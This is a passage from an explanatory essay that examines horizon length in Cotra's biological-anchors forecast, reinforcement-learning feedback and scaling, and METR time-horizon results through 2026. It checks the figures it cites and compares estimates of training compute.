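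But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These approaches may have been new or just rare, since an approach that the original model used 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 per cent of the time.

Results from giving each model many attempts are also mixed. Training usually increased the number of mathematics problems the model solved on its first attempt, but often reduced the number it solved within 1,024 attempts, perhaps because training had suppressed approaches that some problems need. On BoxNet, a task where the original model rarely succeeded, training raised the share solved on the first attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

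The 2026 essay also uses a comparison with imitation to argue that the target of training matters more than the number of bits. Training a model to predict the tokens of its own successful attempts gives it a loss on every token, yet this works less well than reinforcement learning. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself. The only new information in them is which attempts succeeded, so imitation has no more bits to learn from than reinforcement learning does, and it ignores the failures.

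The bit count is a much better argument against training a model from scratch with outcome rewards than against using them after pretraining. By Ord's rough figures, GPT-4's 10^13 training tokens provided about 3 × 10^13 bits. At one bit per 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning would need 3 × 10^17 tokens to provide as many, which is infeasible. R1-Zero needed less than a millionth of that number of bits because pretraining had already supplied the rest.

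### Whether few bits mean narrow gains

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning succeeds by teaching narrow skills in great depth. As developers shift compute towards it, he expects fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in earlier models, which learned from text on many subjects.

Studies of mathematics training partly support his view. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues found that such training improved performance on other mathematics tests but hardly helped with programming or science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

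The shortage of bits may not explain the narrow gains. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained both models to imitate 40,000 written solutions to mathematics problems, which provided feedback on every token. The Gemma model got worse at every kind of non-mathematical task they tested, and the Qwen model got worse at many of them. Narrow data can therefore produce narrow gains even when feedback is dense. Pretraining probably produces broad gains more because its text is varied than because it provides many bits per token.

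### How performance grows with compute

Bit counts only limit what a model could learn, so the actual return on compute has to come from experiments. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to measure it on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

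R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. At B = 2, about the value for their best recipe, a run has made 10 per cent of its total gain at a third of C_mid and 90 per cent at three times C_mid, so most of the improvement comes within a ninefold increase in compute. Training the same model on the same problems beyond that point achieves little.

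Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training, and the model stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer made one of the largest improvements, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Before this change, the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different token probabilities, which can bias the gradient.

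Khatri and colleagues also raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. This is close to an experiment on horizon length, and the slower start is what we would expect if feedback took longer to arrive. But the higher limit also gave the model more room to reason, so we can't isolate the effect of the wait from this result.

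Extra compute can also pay for more attempts at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divided the total number of attempts into

problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates.

As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. On a set of easier problems it settled at 512, and 2,048 did no better. More attempts reduce the noise in the gradient, as any larger batch does. On harder problems, they helped mainly by finding rare successes. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no success, compared with 0.6 per cent of groups of 512.

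Tan and colleagues fitted a power law instead of an S-curve. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the failure rate L followed

log L = −k log C + E,

where k measures how efficiently a model learns and E is a constant for each model. Larger models had a higher k, but the increase slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model even did better than the 72-billion one for the same compute, because it could make more updates. The team could also reuse each problem up to 25 times with no clear loss, although 100 times led to overfitting. This makes sense if one attempt reveals at most a bit, because the same problem still has something to teach on the next attempt.

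It is hard to tell early in a run which kind of curve it will follow. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (success rate against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 updates of two runs, and both curves fitted almost perfectly. When they continued the runs to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming began to level off. The forecasts were good for mathematics and less reliable for programming and planning.

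The returns may also be poor compared with other uses of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models and found that reinforcement-learning compute typically has to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute, which lets a model reason for longer when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

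Even if Ord's ratio is right, a shortage of bits doesn't by itself explain why the curve for reinforcement learning is flatter. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit as pretraining, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply against the logarithm of compute. A constant horizon multiplier in Cotra's formula would have the same effect. For the curve to be flatter, each bit has to take more and more compute as training goes on. That could happen if the answers get longer, or if the model starts solving nearly all of its problems.

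### The share of training compute

Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, equal to 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. Each of the 5.3 million attempts used an average of about 68 seconds of GPU time and earned a reward carrying at most one bit of information. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't show how developers divide their compute in 2026.

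Developers can sustain such increases only while reinforcement learning uses little compute compared with pretraining. Suppose a developer starts with reinforcement learning at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute, as in R1-Zero, and keeps pretraining the same. The first tenfold increase brings reinforcement learning to 37.5 per cent and raises total compute by about a third. The second brings it to almost four times pretraining and more than triples the total. Ord makes the same point about the recent gains, which he says came from a very low base.

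The small share for R1-Zero also limits what its success can show about horizons. Training that uses a very large amount of compute per bit can still be practical if a few million bits are enough. R1-Zero shows that they can be enough for mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, but not that they would be enough for work that is less like what the model learned in pretraining.

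### Tasks that take hours

Longer tasks require more compute per attempt. Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and that the version updated in May 2025 used about 23,000. Agent tasks use far more. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including both tokens read and tokens written, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens on such a task. A pass-or-fail result then provides at most one bit per million tokens, about a three-millionth of his figure for pretraining.

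Writing a token and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter. At that rate, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on as many attempts as R1-Zero (5.3 million), would need 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP if each answer were 10,000 tokens long. Million-token answers would raise the total to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13 times GPT-3's entire training compute. These figures leave out attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer.

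Writing also takes more processor time than its FLOP count suggests. During pretraining, a model can process all the tokens of a passage at once, because the text already exists. When it writes, it has to produce tokens one after another, and the processors spend much of their time moving data from memory instead of calculating.

Slow tools add to the time without adding much computation. Suppose an agent writes a million tokens at 100 tokens per second, which takes 2.8 hours. If it also makes 60 tool calls, such as running a program's tests, and they average two minutes each, one attempt takes nearly five hours. If every update had to wait for new attempts, R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take almost six years, no matter how many attempts ran in parallel.

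Developers can have the model write new answers while training continues. Khatri and colleagues did this, letting training get up to eight updates ahead. In the hypothetical run, this would cut six years to about nine months. But the model then learns from attempts that older versions of it began, the same problem that OpenAI met when its Dota program had to finish whole matches. Khatri and colleagues found that a limit of eight updates worked best, but they trained on mathematics, where an attempt takes far less time. A run with five-hour attempts would probably need fewer and larger updates.

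Making an agent reliable takes even more compute, because results become easier to predict as the success rate rises. Ord notes that many practical uses require success rates above 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, an attempt carries the same 0.08 bits as at 1 per cent, so with million-token attempts the model has to write about 12 million tokens for each bit.

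## How horizon length widens compute forecasts

To forecast the compute needed to train transformative AI, Cotra had to estimate the horizon length for a model that did not exist yet, on tasks nobody had defined. She called this her biggest source of uncertainty because she considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

Cotra told Filan that her estimate of total compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The horizon lengths she considered cover nine of those. The rest comes mainly from uncertainty about model size and from other ways of estimating the compute. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report, she warned that her quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

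### The argument from evolution

A lot of useful work needs only a short horizon. Cotra guessed that models trained on short-horizon problems could automate more than 5 per cent of economically valuable labour or make it much more efficient. Her examples are made up of short, fairly repetitive tasks, and include telemarketing, booking appointments, finding citations and tying knots in a factory.

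Transformative AI is a harder target, because a model trained in 2020 would have had to make the world economy double by about 2024. Cotra saw two ways this could happen. The model could replace people in a wide range of jobs, which would require learning new skills at work as efficiently as they do. Or it could speed up research by much more than ten times, with little help from human researchers, who couldn't keep up. Either way, it would have to learn things that its training data didn't fully cover.

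Ordinary training is far less efficient than human learning. Professional players of games like Dota train for a few years, while OpenAI's Dota program trained for 7,000 subjective years. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost every language-based job. Researchers had used gradient descent, the standard method of updating a network, for decades without making it dramatically more efficient. Cotra therefore doubted that they would hand-design a learning rule that could match human learning. She expected them to rely on meta-learning, in which training produces a model with its own, better way of learning.

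Cotra bases her argument for long horizons on how animals acquired the ability to learn new skills. Dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep, and crows and octopuses can learn to do things their ancestors never had to do. Cotra thinks natural selection improved this ability over hundreds of millions of generations. Selection depends on which animals survive and reproduce, and a generation probably lasted several months or years for most of that time. If it takes about a generation to find out which of two similar brains learns better, a developer might need training data points that each last about as long.

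Cotra calls this a "naive" default. She claims only that each test of a model might take as long as a generation, not that training would take as much compute as evolution.

Cotra suggests that such training might involve many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The hope is that rivalry between the copies would favour general intelligence, as rivalry between early humans may have done. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale, with AI teams that played hide-and-seek and developed strategies nobody had taught them. For Cotra's transformative model, a one-year episode would take 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3's entire training.

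### Whether a generation is the right length

The length of a generation is a doubtful guide to the length of a data point. Natural selection works only through survival and reproduction, but a developer can test learning directly. In Cotra's video-game example, an hour of play is enough to show whether a model has learned the game. She also notes that reproductive success was often a very noisy signal, and that artificial environments could test the desired behaviour much more cleanly.

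Feedback from natural selection can be noisy. Suppose animals have two surviving offspring on average, with a variance of two, and a mutation raises the average by 1 per cent. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 40,000 lives with the mutation and 40,000 without it. Cotra's full definition of effective horizon includes noise, so evolution's horizon would be tens of thousands of lifetimes. Her formula puts ordinary noise in K instead, so it counts one lifetime as one data point. But evolution is so wasteful that it is a poor guide to how long a well-designed test has to last.

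People work towards outcomes well over a generation away. Cotra takes this as a reason to expect that some behaviour learned on shorter horizons carries over to longer ones.

GPT-3 trained with a horizon of one token but could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, which is some evidence that short-horizon training can produce learning ability. Cotra considered this impressive but limited, because the tasks were too short to test whether the model could learn something new over hours. She thought meta-learning had made little progress by 2020 because models were too small, horizons were too short, or both. That explanation fits the facts, but so does the possibility that larger models would learn to learn without long horizons.

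The argument also assumes that a single model has to do the transformative work. Cotra made this assumption to have something concrete to estimate, and she told Filan that several specialised models might transform the economy together before any one model could. People could also do the parts that need long experience and leave the rest to models.

Developers can shorten the wait further with imitation, human ratings and the other methods on Cotra's list. If meta-learning naively requires several months per data point, Cotra thought these methods could plausibly reduce that by two or three orders of magnitude, to between a few hours and about a day. She thought a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude, to seconds or minutes, was less likely.

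### Three ranges

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude, and made each range a separate hypothesis about training compute. Within a range, she gave every factor of ten the same probability, so a horizon between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000 seconds.

| Hypothesis | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training FLOP | Weight |
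|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million seconds (12 days) | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion seconds (32 years) | 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |

The short range starts close to the shortest horizons used in 2020, and the long range extends beyond the time early humans took to grow up and reproduce.

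The report gives the lower end of the long range as about 8.8 hours, which must be a mistake. A range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would span 4.5 orders of magnitude and have a median of about 65 days. A lower end of a million seconds matches the stated width and median of one year, and it is also the figure in Epoch AI's summary.

The compute medians don't quite fit together either. Horizon length multiplies compute, and each range is 1,000 times longer than the one before, so the medians should also be about 1,000 times apart. Cotra's are about 3,000 times apart. Epoch AI lists 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37, which are about 300 times apart. Rounding probably explains both discrepancies. Medians of about 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 would have the right spacing, and the first and last could be rounded up or down to a power of ten.

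Even the lowest median was unaffordable in 2020. At Cotra's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion.

The choice of range also affects when training becomes affordable. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected the price of compute to halve about every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also expected spending to double every two years after 2025, up to a limit. Together, these three trends would make up for a horizon 1,000 times longer in about eight years, or about twelve once spending stops growing. Moving from the short range to the long one therefore delays the forecast by roughly 15 to 25 years, or more if compute prices fall or algorithms improve more slowly than expected.

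### The weights

The long horizon was Cotra's default view, yet she gave it the lowest weight of the three horizons, because each weight is the probability that a hypothesis describes the least compute that would be enough. She thought there was an 80 per cent chance that developers could use 2020 algorithms to train a transformative model with no more compute than the long-horizon hypothesis estimates. She gave 65 of those 80 points to hypotheses with lower compute estimates, which left 15 for the long horizon. She could also see how someone might lower the 80 per cent to about a third.

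Cotra's text gives the short range a weight of 20 per cent and the long range 15 per cent, as does the table in Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Epoch AI's summary swaps these two weights.

The three ranges have a combined weight of 65 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to the genome anchor, which uses long horizons but far fewer data points. Two other hypotheses don't multiply by a horizon at all:

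- The lifetime anchor, with a weight of 5 per cent, starts from the compute a human brain performs between birth and age 32. Its median is about 10^28 FLOP.
- The evolution anchor, with a weight of 10 per cent, starts from the compute performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Its median is about 10^41 FLOP.

The last 10 per cent covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any of the hypotheses predict.

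If we consider only the three ranges, in proportion to their weights, the median horizon is about five hours, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the horizon lies between 9 seconds and 1.6 years. The upper figure is about 5 million times the lower one, so the compute forecast would span nearly seven orders of magnitude even if everything else in the formula were certain.

The horizon affects the middle of the forecast much less than its width. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the model's estimates barely change if only the medium-horizon anchor remains.

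Cotra also lowered the probability of the smallest compute estimates. Under the short-horizon hypothesis, some were so low that companies could have afforded to train a transformative model by 2020. If those estimates were right, she thought, a company would probably have done so, or at least have trained models with a massive economic impact. She ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP. The short-horizon hypothesis lost about a tenth of its probability, while the medium and long ones lost less than a twentieth.

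The weights don't come from experiments, and other people chose different ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell*, a summary of the report for general readers, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky (2021) wrote that technical reviewers found the treatment of horizon length the most contentious part of the analysis. Some believed that the most important tasks, or perhaps all of them, would turn out to be at the end of the range that needs less compute.

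Karnofsky agreed that Cotra's treatment erred on the side of too much compute. He gave the example of a model that gets a million tries at reading an unfinished essay and writing a good next sentence. It could then write a long essay by repeating that step, without practising on whole essays. The important question is whether the hardest tasks, such as original research, also divide into short ones. The example doesn't settle this, because an essay written this way could have good sentences and a poor argument.

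In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn's best guess gives the short, medium and long horizon ranges weights of 24, 35 and 17 per cent, almost the same proportions as Cotra's. His "aggressive" version gives 40 per cent to the short range and only 10 per cent to the long one.

### When training mixes horizons

The three ranges describe uncertainty about a single horizon length, but one training run can teach skills with many horizons. The H in the formula must then be the average horizon over all the data points, and a few data points with very long horizons can account for most of that average.

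On the view that long-horizon training dominates, Cotra notes that

H ≥ p × H_long,

where p is the share of data points with a long horizon and H_long is their length. If they last a year and make up 10 per cent of the data, the average is at least 36 days, which is in the long range. At 1 per cent, it is only in the medium range. Long-horizon training can therefore take nearly all the compute even when the average horizon is only medium.

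Data spread evenly over the timescales still has a long average horizon. With ten timescales from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the last and each with a tenth of the data points, the average is 3.5 years, and the longest timescale takes 90 per cent of the compute.

In Cotra's decay model of partial transfer between timescales, the longer ones get fewer data points. Each takes a share q of what the shorter ones leave, and the longest takes the rest. The average horizon in seconds is

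H = Σ q(1 − q)^k × 10^k + (1 − q)^9 × 10^9,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 8. Each step up makes the data points ten times longer but reduces their number by a factor of 1 − q. The compute spent on each timescale is therefore 10(1 − q) times the compute spent on the one before, apart from the last. This factor is 8 when q is 0.2 and 2 when q is 0.8. It falls to 1 only when q reaches 0.9.

| q | Average horizon | Share of data points lasting a billion seconds | Their share of the compute |
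|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 13% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 1 in 512 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 7.4 hours | 1 in 51,000 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 1 in 2 million | 56% |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 1 in a billion | 11% |

When q is 0.8, only one data point in two million lasts 32 years, but these data points use more than half of the compute. Cotra's transformative model needs 6.5 × 10^14 data points, so over 300 million of them would last 32 years each.

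Cotra's figure of 4.4 years depends on giving the longest timescale everything left over. If it took only a share q of the remainder, as the other timescales do, the average would be about 1.1 years. The model also uses the same q at every step, although skills might transfer well from seconds to minutes and badly from months to years.

Cotra didn't have evidence that could determine q. She found that different intuitions about how horizons mix explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to. As the table shows, two people who agree on everything else, including the length of the longest tasks, can differ by a factor of 150,000 in their compute estimates if one thinks q is 0.2 and the other 0.8.

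### The genome as a limit on long-horizon learning

The genome anchor is an attempt to bound how much a model would have to learn over long horizons. The human genome contains about 750 million bytes of information. Everything natural selection has encoded in the genes about how to build a good learner has to fit in that space, along with the plan for the rest of the body. If a model has to learn only about that much from long-horizon training, it may need far fewer data points than the full size of the network suggests.

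Cotra gave this hypothesis the same F as before, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but set P to 7.5 × 10^8, one parameter per byte of the genome. Its horizons run from 1 to 32 years, with a midpoint of about five. According to Epoch AI, it has no short-horizon version because it assumes a search similar to evolution's, in which feedback on a genome is sparse.

With the constants from Cotra's worked example, the model needs 2.1 × 10^10 data points, about 30,000 times fewer than the ordinary network. Training takes about 4 × 10^34 FLOP. Her median, which comes from probability distributions instead of single values, is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, roughly ten times lower.

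Cotra considered two interpretations of the hypothesis. One is that researchers could soon build a transformative model with only 750 million parameters, but she was quite sceptical of this. Each parameter would have to perform about 13 million FLOP per subjective second, whereas parameters in typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass. Researchers would probably need to know a lot about how genes shape the brain to design something so compact. If this were easy, they would already be using similar designs to save compute. It is also unclear whether gradient descent could find a good model among such designs.

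The other interpretation keeps the ordinary network and uses the genome only to estimate how many of its data points need a long horizon. If 2.1 × 10^10 of the 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly one in 30,000, last about five years, the average horizon is about an hour and a half, which is in the medium range. If one data point per byte were enough, the average would be about three minutes. A model could therefore need experience lasting years and still have an average horizon of minutes or hours. Cotra found this interpretation more plausible but was somewhat sceptical of it.

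Her main evidence against both versions comes from mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. She applied the anchor to the model that learns new video games, with one hour-long data point per byte. Training would take 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP and cost less than $3 million, compared with about $200 million in her original estimate. Researchers had tried to build models that could learn complex skills within minutes or hours, and at that price she would have expected more success by 2020.

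This is reasonable evidence against using genome size as an estimate of the long-horizon data required, but weaker evidence against using it as an upper limit, because the researchers may have failed for other reasons, such as poor training environments. Mice and people also learn very differently despite having genomes of the same size, so genome size can't measure how well an animal learns.

The limit also covers only what people inherit through genes. People learn many long-term strategies, such as how to run a farm or organise research, from others. A model can learn some of these from text with a horizon of one token, so they don't necessarily add to the long-horizon data it needs.

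### Epoch's objection

The main objection in the research summary *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* is that using the final task's horizon for all of training overestimates the compute. For example, suppose a task has a one-year horizon, but only one data point in 30,000 has to last a year and the rest last a second. The average horizon is then about 18 minutes, so using a year for every data point overstates the compute by a factor of nearly 30,000.

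A better compute estimate would need the right average horizon length, which researchers can't measure for a task that no model can yet learn. If they estimate it from the feedback people get, small errors can change the average a lot. In Cotra's decay model, raising the parameter q from 0.7 to 0.8 shortens the average horizon from 7.4 hours to 15 minutes.

The summary's author concludes in the discussion below it that forecasters can still use a broad distribution like Cotra's, perhaps leaning towards shorter horizons, but that refining it further is probably too hard to be worth the effort.

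One reader suggested that the exponent α might be an even larger problem. The reader estimated that if α could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6, the number of data points could range from about 10^7 to 10^24. That range spans 17 orders of magnitude, almost twice as many as Cotra's range of horizons. The author still thought an exponent of 1 more likely than not.

A better estimate of the horizon would be very useful. Knowing which of Cotra's three ranges was correct would reduce the horizon's 80 per cent interval from nearly seven orders of magnitude to 2.4. The objection is therefore strongest as a claim that such an estimate is hard to make. Researchers can experiment with horizons of minutes or hours, but to extend their results to a year, which is almost 9,000 times as long as an hour, they would have to assume that the same relationship held throughout.

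## What models trained since 2020 show

By 2026, AI models could do many software tasks that take people a working day or more. Training them took far less compute than Cotra's formula gives if every data point has to last as long as the task. This is good evidence that, at least for software, most of the training can have a much shorter horizon than the finished model's tasks. It is weaker evidence about transformative AI, because a program can check most of these software tasks.

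### Sixteen hours of work and 5 × 10^26 FLOP

In May 2026, METR estimated the 50 per cent time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The largest training-compute estimate that Epoch AI had published by September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. These figures are for different models, and newer models may have used more compute, so they support only an order-of-magnitude comparison.

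By Cotra's formula, training a model of GPT-3's size takes 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP if each data point is one token. If each data point were instead a task that takes a person 16 hours, and those hours count as subjective hours, it would contain about 170,000 tokens. Training would then take about 10^29 FLOP, 200 times the estimate for Grok 4's training. The developer would also need 1.7 trillion attempts at such tasks, while R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 5.3 million attempts, all far shorter.

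METR's measurements are uncertain, but not by a factor of 200. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

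ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying human time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get only slightly harder for models as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

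### Kokotajlo's case and Cotra's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, argued for short average horizons soon after Cotra's report. GPT-3 had impressed him by learning so much from feedback on single tokens, even though it was small and trained only on text. He pointed out that the human brain updates constantly, so its average horizon might be around a second. He conceded that people might be able to learn this way only because evolution had already done so much of the training. But a short average still allows some training on long tasks, since a model could mostly predict its next input and occasionally make and carry out plans lasting days.

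Kokotajlo put weights of 50, 20 and 10 per cent on Cotra's short, medium and long horizon ranges. The researcher he was debating chose 30, 40 and 10, and agreed that a model might learn mainly from short-horizon pretraining and then practise the long task with little extra compute. When each tried putting all the weight on short horizons in his own version of Cotra's model, one got a median date of 2031 and the other 2041, so much of their disagreement came from other assumptions.

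Cotra moved in the same direction in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent, and gave 15 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. One reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought the model would only need to automate most of the work in machine-learning research, because much faster AI research would soon produce models that could do the rest.

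This weakened Cotra's main argument for long horizons, which was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently. A model that writes code for AI research may not need to, if its work stays close to its training data. There is a lot of code to train on, and Cotra thought that most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that led to it.

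She also gave significant weight to a new hypothesis, that training a transformative model takes about as much compute as training a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain. The horizon under this hypothesis is about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for her original short range. Developers could still add reinforcement learning if it needed far less data than pretraining. R1-Zero later followed that pattern, using less than 4 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

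Cotra kept her earlier view of meta-learning. She had seen little evidence that developers could use little compute to train a model to pick up skills that take people hours to learn. She now expected that ability to arrive after coding models trained on short horizons had sped up AI research enormously.

She has since joined METR, and in January 2026 she expected the longest 50 per cent time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 she wrote, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that this already looked much too conservative, and guessed over 100 hours for the kind of software task in METR's suite. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo also moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new data.

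### Faster algorithms

Cotra's totals are in 2020 FLOP, meaning the compute a model would need with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms reduce that amount. She forecast that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, but Epoch's later data suggest about 200 per cent, or a tripling each year. Astral Codex Ten's review identifies the efficiency forecast as the main input she got wrong. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate.

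The low figure came mostly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, because she thought researchers could optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative task that no model could yet do. She said she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. Later research found that the speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and the image task was an easy one.

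If progress cuts compute requirements threefold each year, five years of it cuts them 243-fold. That would reduce the 10^29 FLOP for the GPT-3-sized model to about 4 × 10^26, slightly less than the estimate for Grok 4. The compute totals alone therefore can't show that training with short horizons was enough. The number of attempts is better evidence, because cutting 1.7 trillion attempts at 16-hour tasks 243-fold would still leave 7 billion.

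The two explanations also overlap. Cotra's formula holds algorithms fixed, so a new method that shortens the wait for feedback counts as algorithmic progress, even though it changes the horizon. Nobody has worked out how much of the annual factor of three came from such methods.

Astral Codex Ten also concludes that models have ruled out the shortest anchor, because they can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours and still aren't artificial general intelligence. That argument treats METR's time horizon as if it were Cotra's horizon length. Under her short-horizon hypothesis, a model trained on data points of seconds or minutes could be transformative, with a median estimate of about 10^31 FLOP for training. Grok 4's compute was about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, roughly 80 times less. The hypothesis would be less plausible if developers had used 10^31 FLOP without success,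 but on these figures they have used far less.

Faster growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) also shortens the delay that a longer horizon adds to a forecast. Cotra forecast that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year in the early 2020s, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch's data. At the higher rate, a horizon 1,000 times longer pushes the forecast date back by about three years, rather than the roughly eight implied by her longer-run assumptions. This holds only if developers keep up that rate, which depends partly on spending that can't grow so fast forever.

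### Practice at long tasks

AI Futures Project argues that models struggle with long tasks because they get too little long-horizon training. When METR gave people a hard task, they usually did better with more time, whereas a model's score levelled off. AI Futures Project gives the example of Claude playing Pokémon, where it wandered for hours through areas that a person would finish in minutes, forgetting where it was and repeating what it had already done.

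By adulthood, people have practised tasks at every timescale, from walking to writing term papers. They also inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection for long-term behaviour, and they learn from fewer examples. The first two points closely resemble Cotra's argument from evolution, but AI Futures Project was more optimistic about dates. It expected developers to add long tasks to training, and models to pick up general skills such as planning and organisation. Once a model has those skills, going from year-long tasks to century-long ones might take less new learning than going from second-long tasks to day-long ones.

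The trend since 2024 fits this account. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and METR suggested that reinforcement learning for agents might explain the change. If models had previously had little practice on long tasks, adding some should have helped a lot. But models also became larger and began to reason for longer before answering over the same period, so the timing can't isolate the effect of longer practice. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

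How easily work can be checked seems to matter a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to verify than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about four. Task length alone can't explain the difference. Easy, inexpensive checks let developers train on more attempts, which supports the view that feedback is the bottleneck, but they also let a model find and fix its own mistakes while it works.

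Models may never need practice at the longest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and people nearly always split projects that take years. If models could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project and assign the pieces to others. Eighty hours is 288,000 seconds, which is in her original medium range of horizon lengths, so even very large projects wouldn't require the long range.

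Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into smaller tasks will fully work. Workers on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and it might take two months to divide six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding. A mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture may also be doing a task that can't be split. Research could include more such tasks than ordinary software development does.

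### Learning an unfamiliar game

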